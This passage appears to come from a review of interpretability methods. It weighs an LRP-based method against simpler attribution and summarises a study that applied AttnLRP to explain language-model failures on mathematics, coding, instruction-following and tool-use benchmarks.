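It is less clear that the job requires LRP. On the yes-or-no questions, the best competing method averaged 87.0 per cent accuracy without using relevance, compared with 87.9 for the LRP-based method. The main experiments don't replace LRP with a simpler attribution such as gradient×input, so they don't measure how much the propagation rules contribute. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to differentiate the relevance itself several times for every word it generates.

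Explaining a model's mistakes has proved harder. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, following instructions and using software tools. In each, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to a correct response. When they found both, they used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

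Only about 200 cases yielded a clean pair of tokens. Many failures have no single wrong token, or no single replacement that would correct the answer, so LRP has nothing suitable to explain. Among the failures with a clean pair, the relevances were informative for some but not for others.
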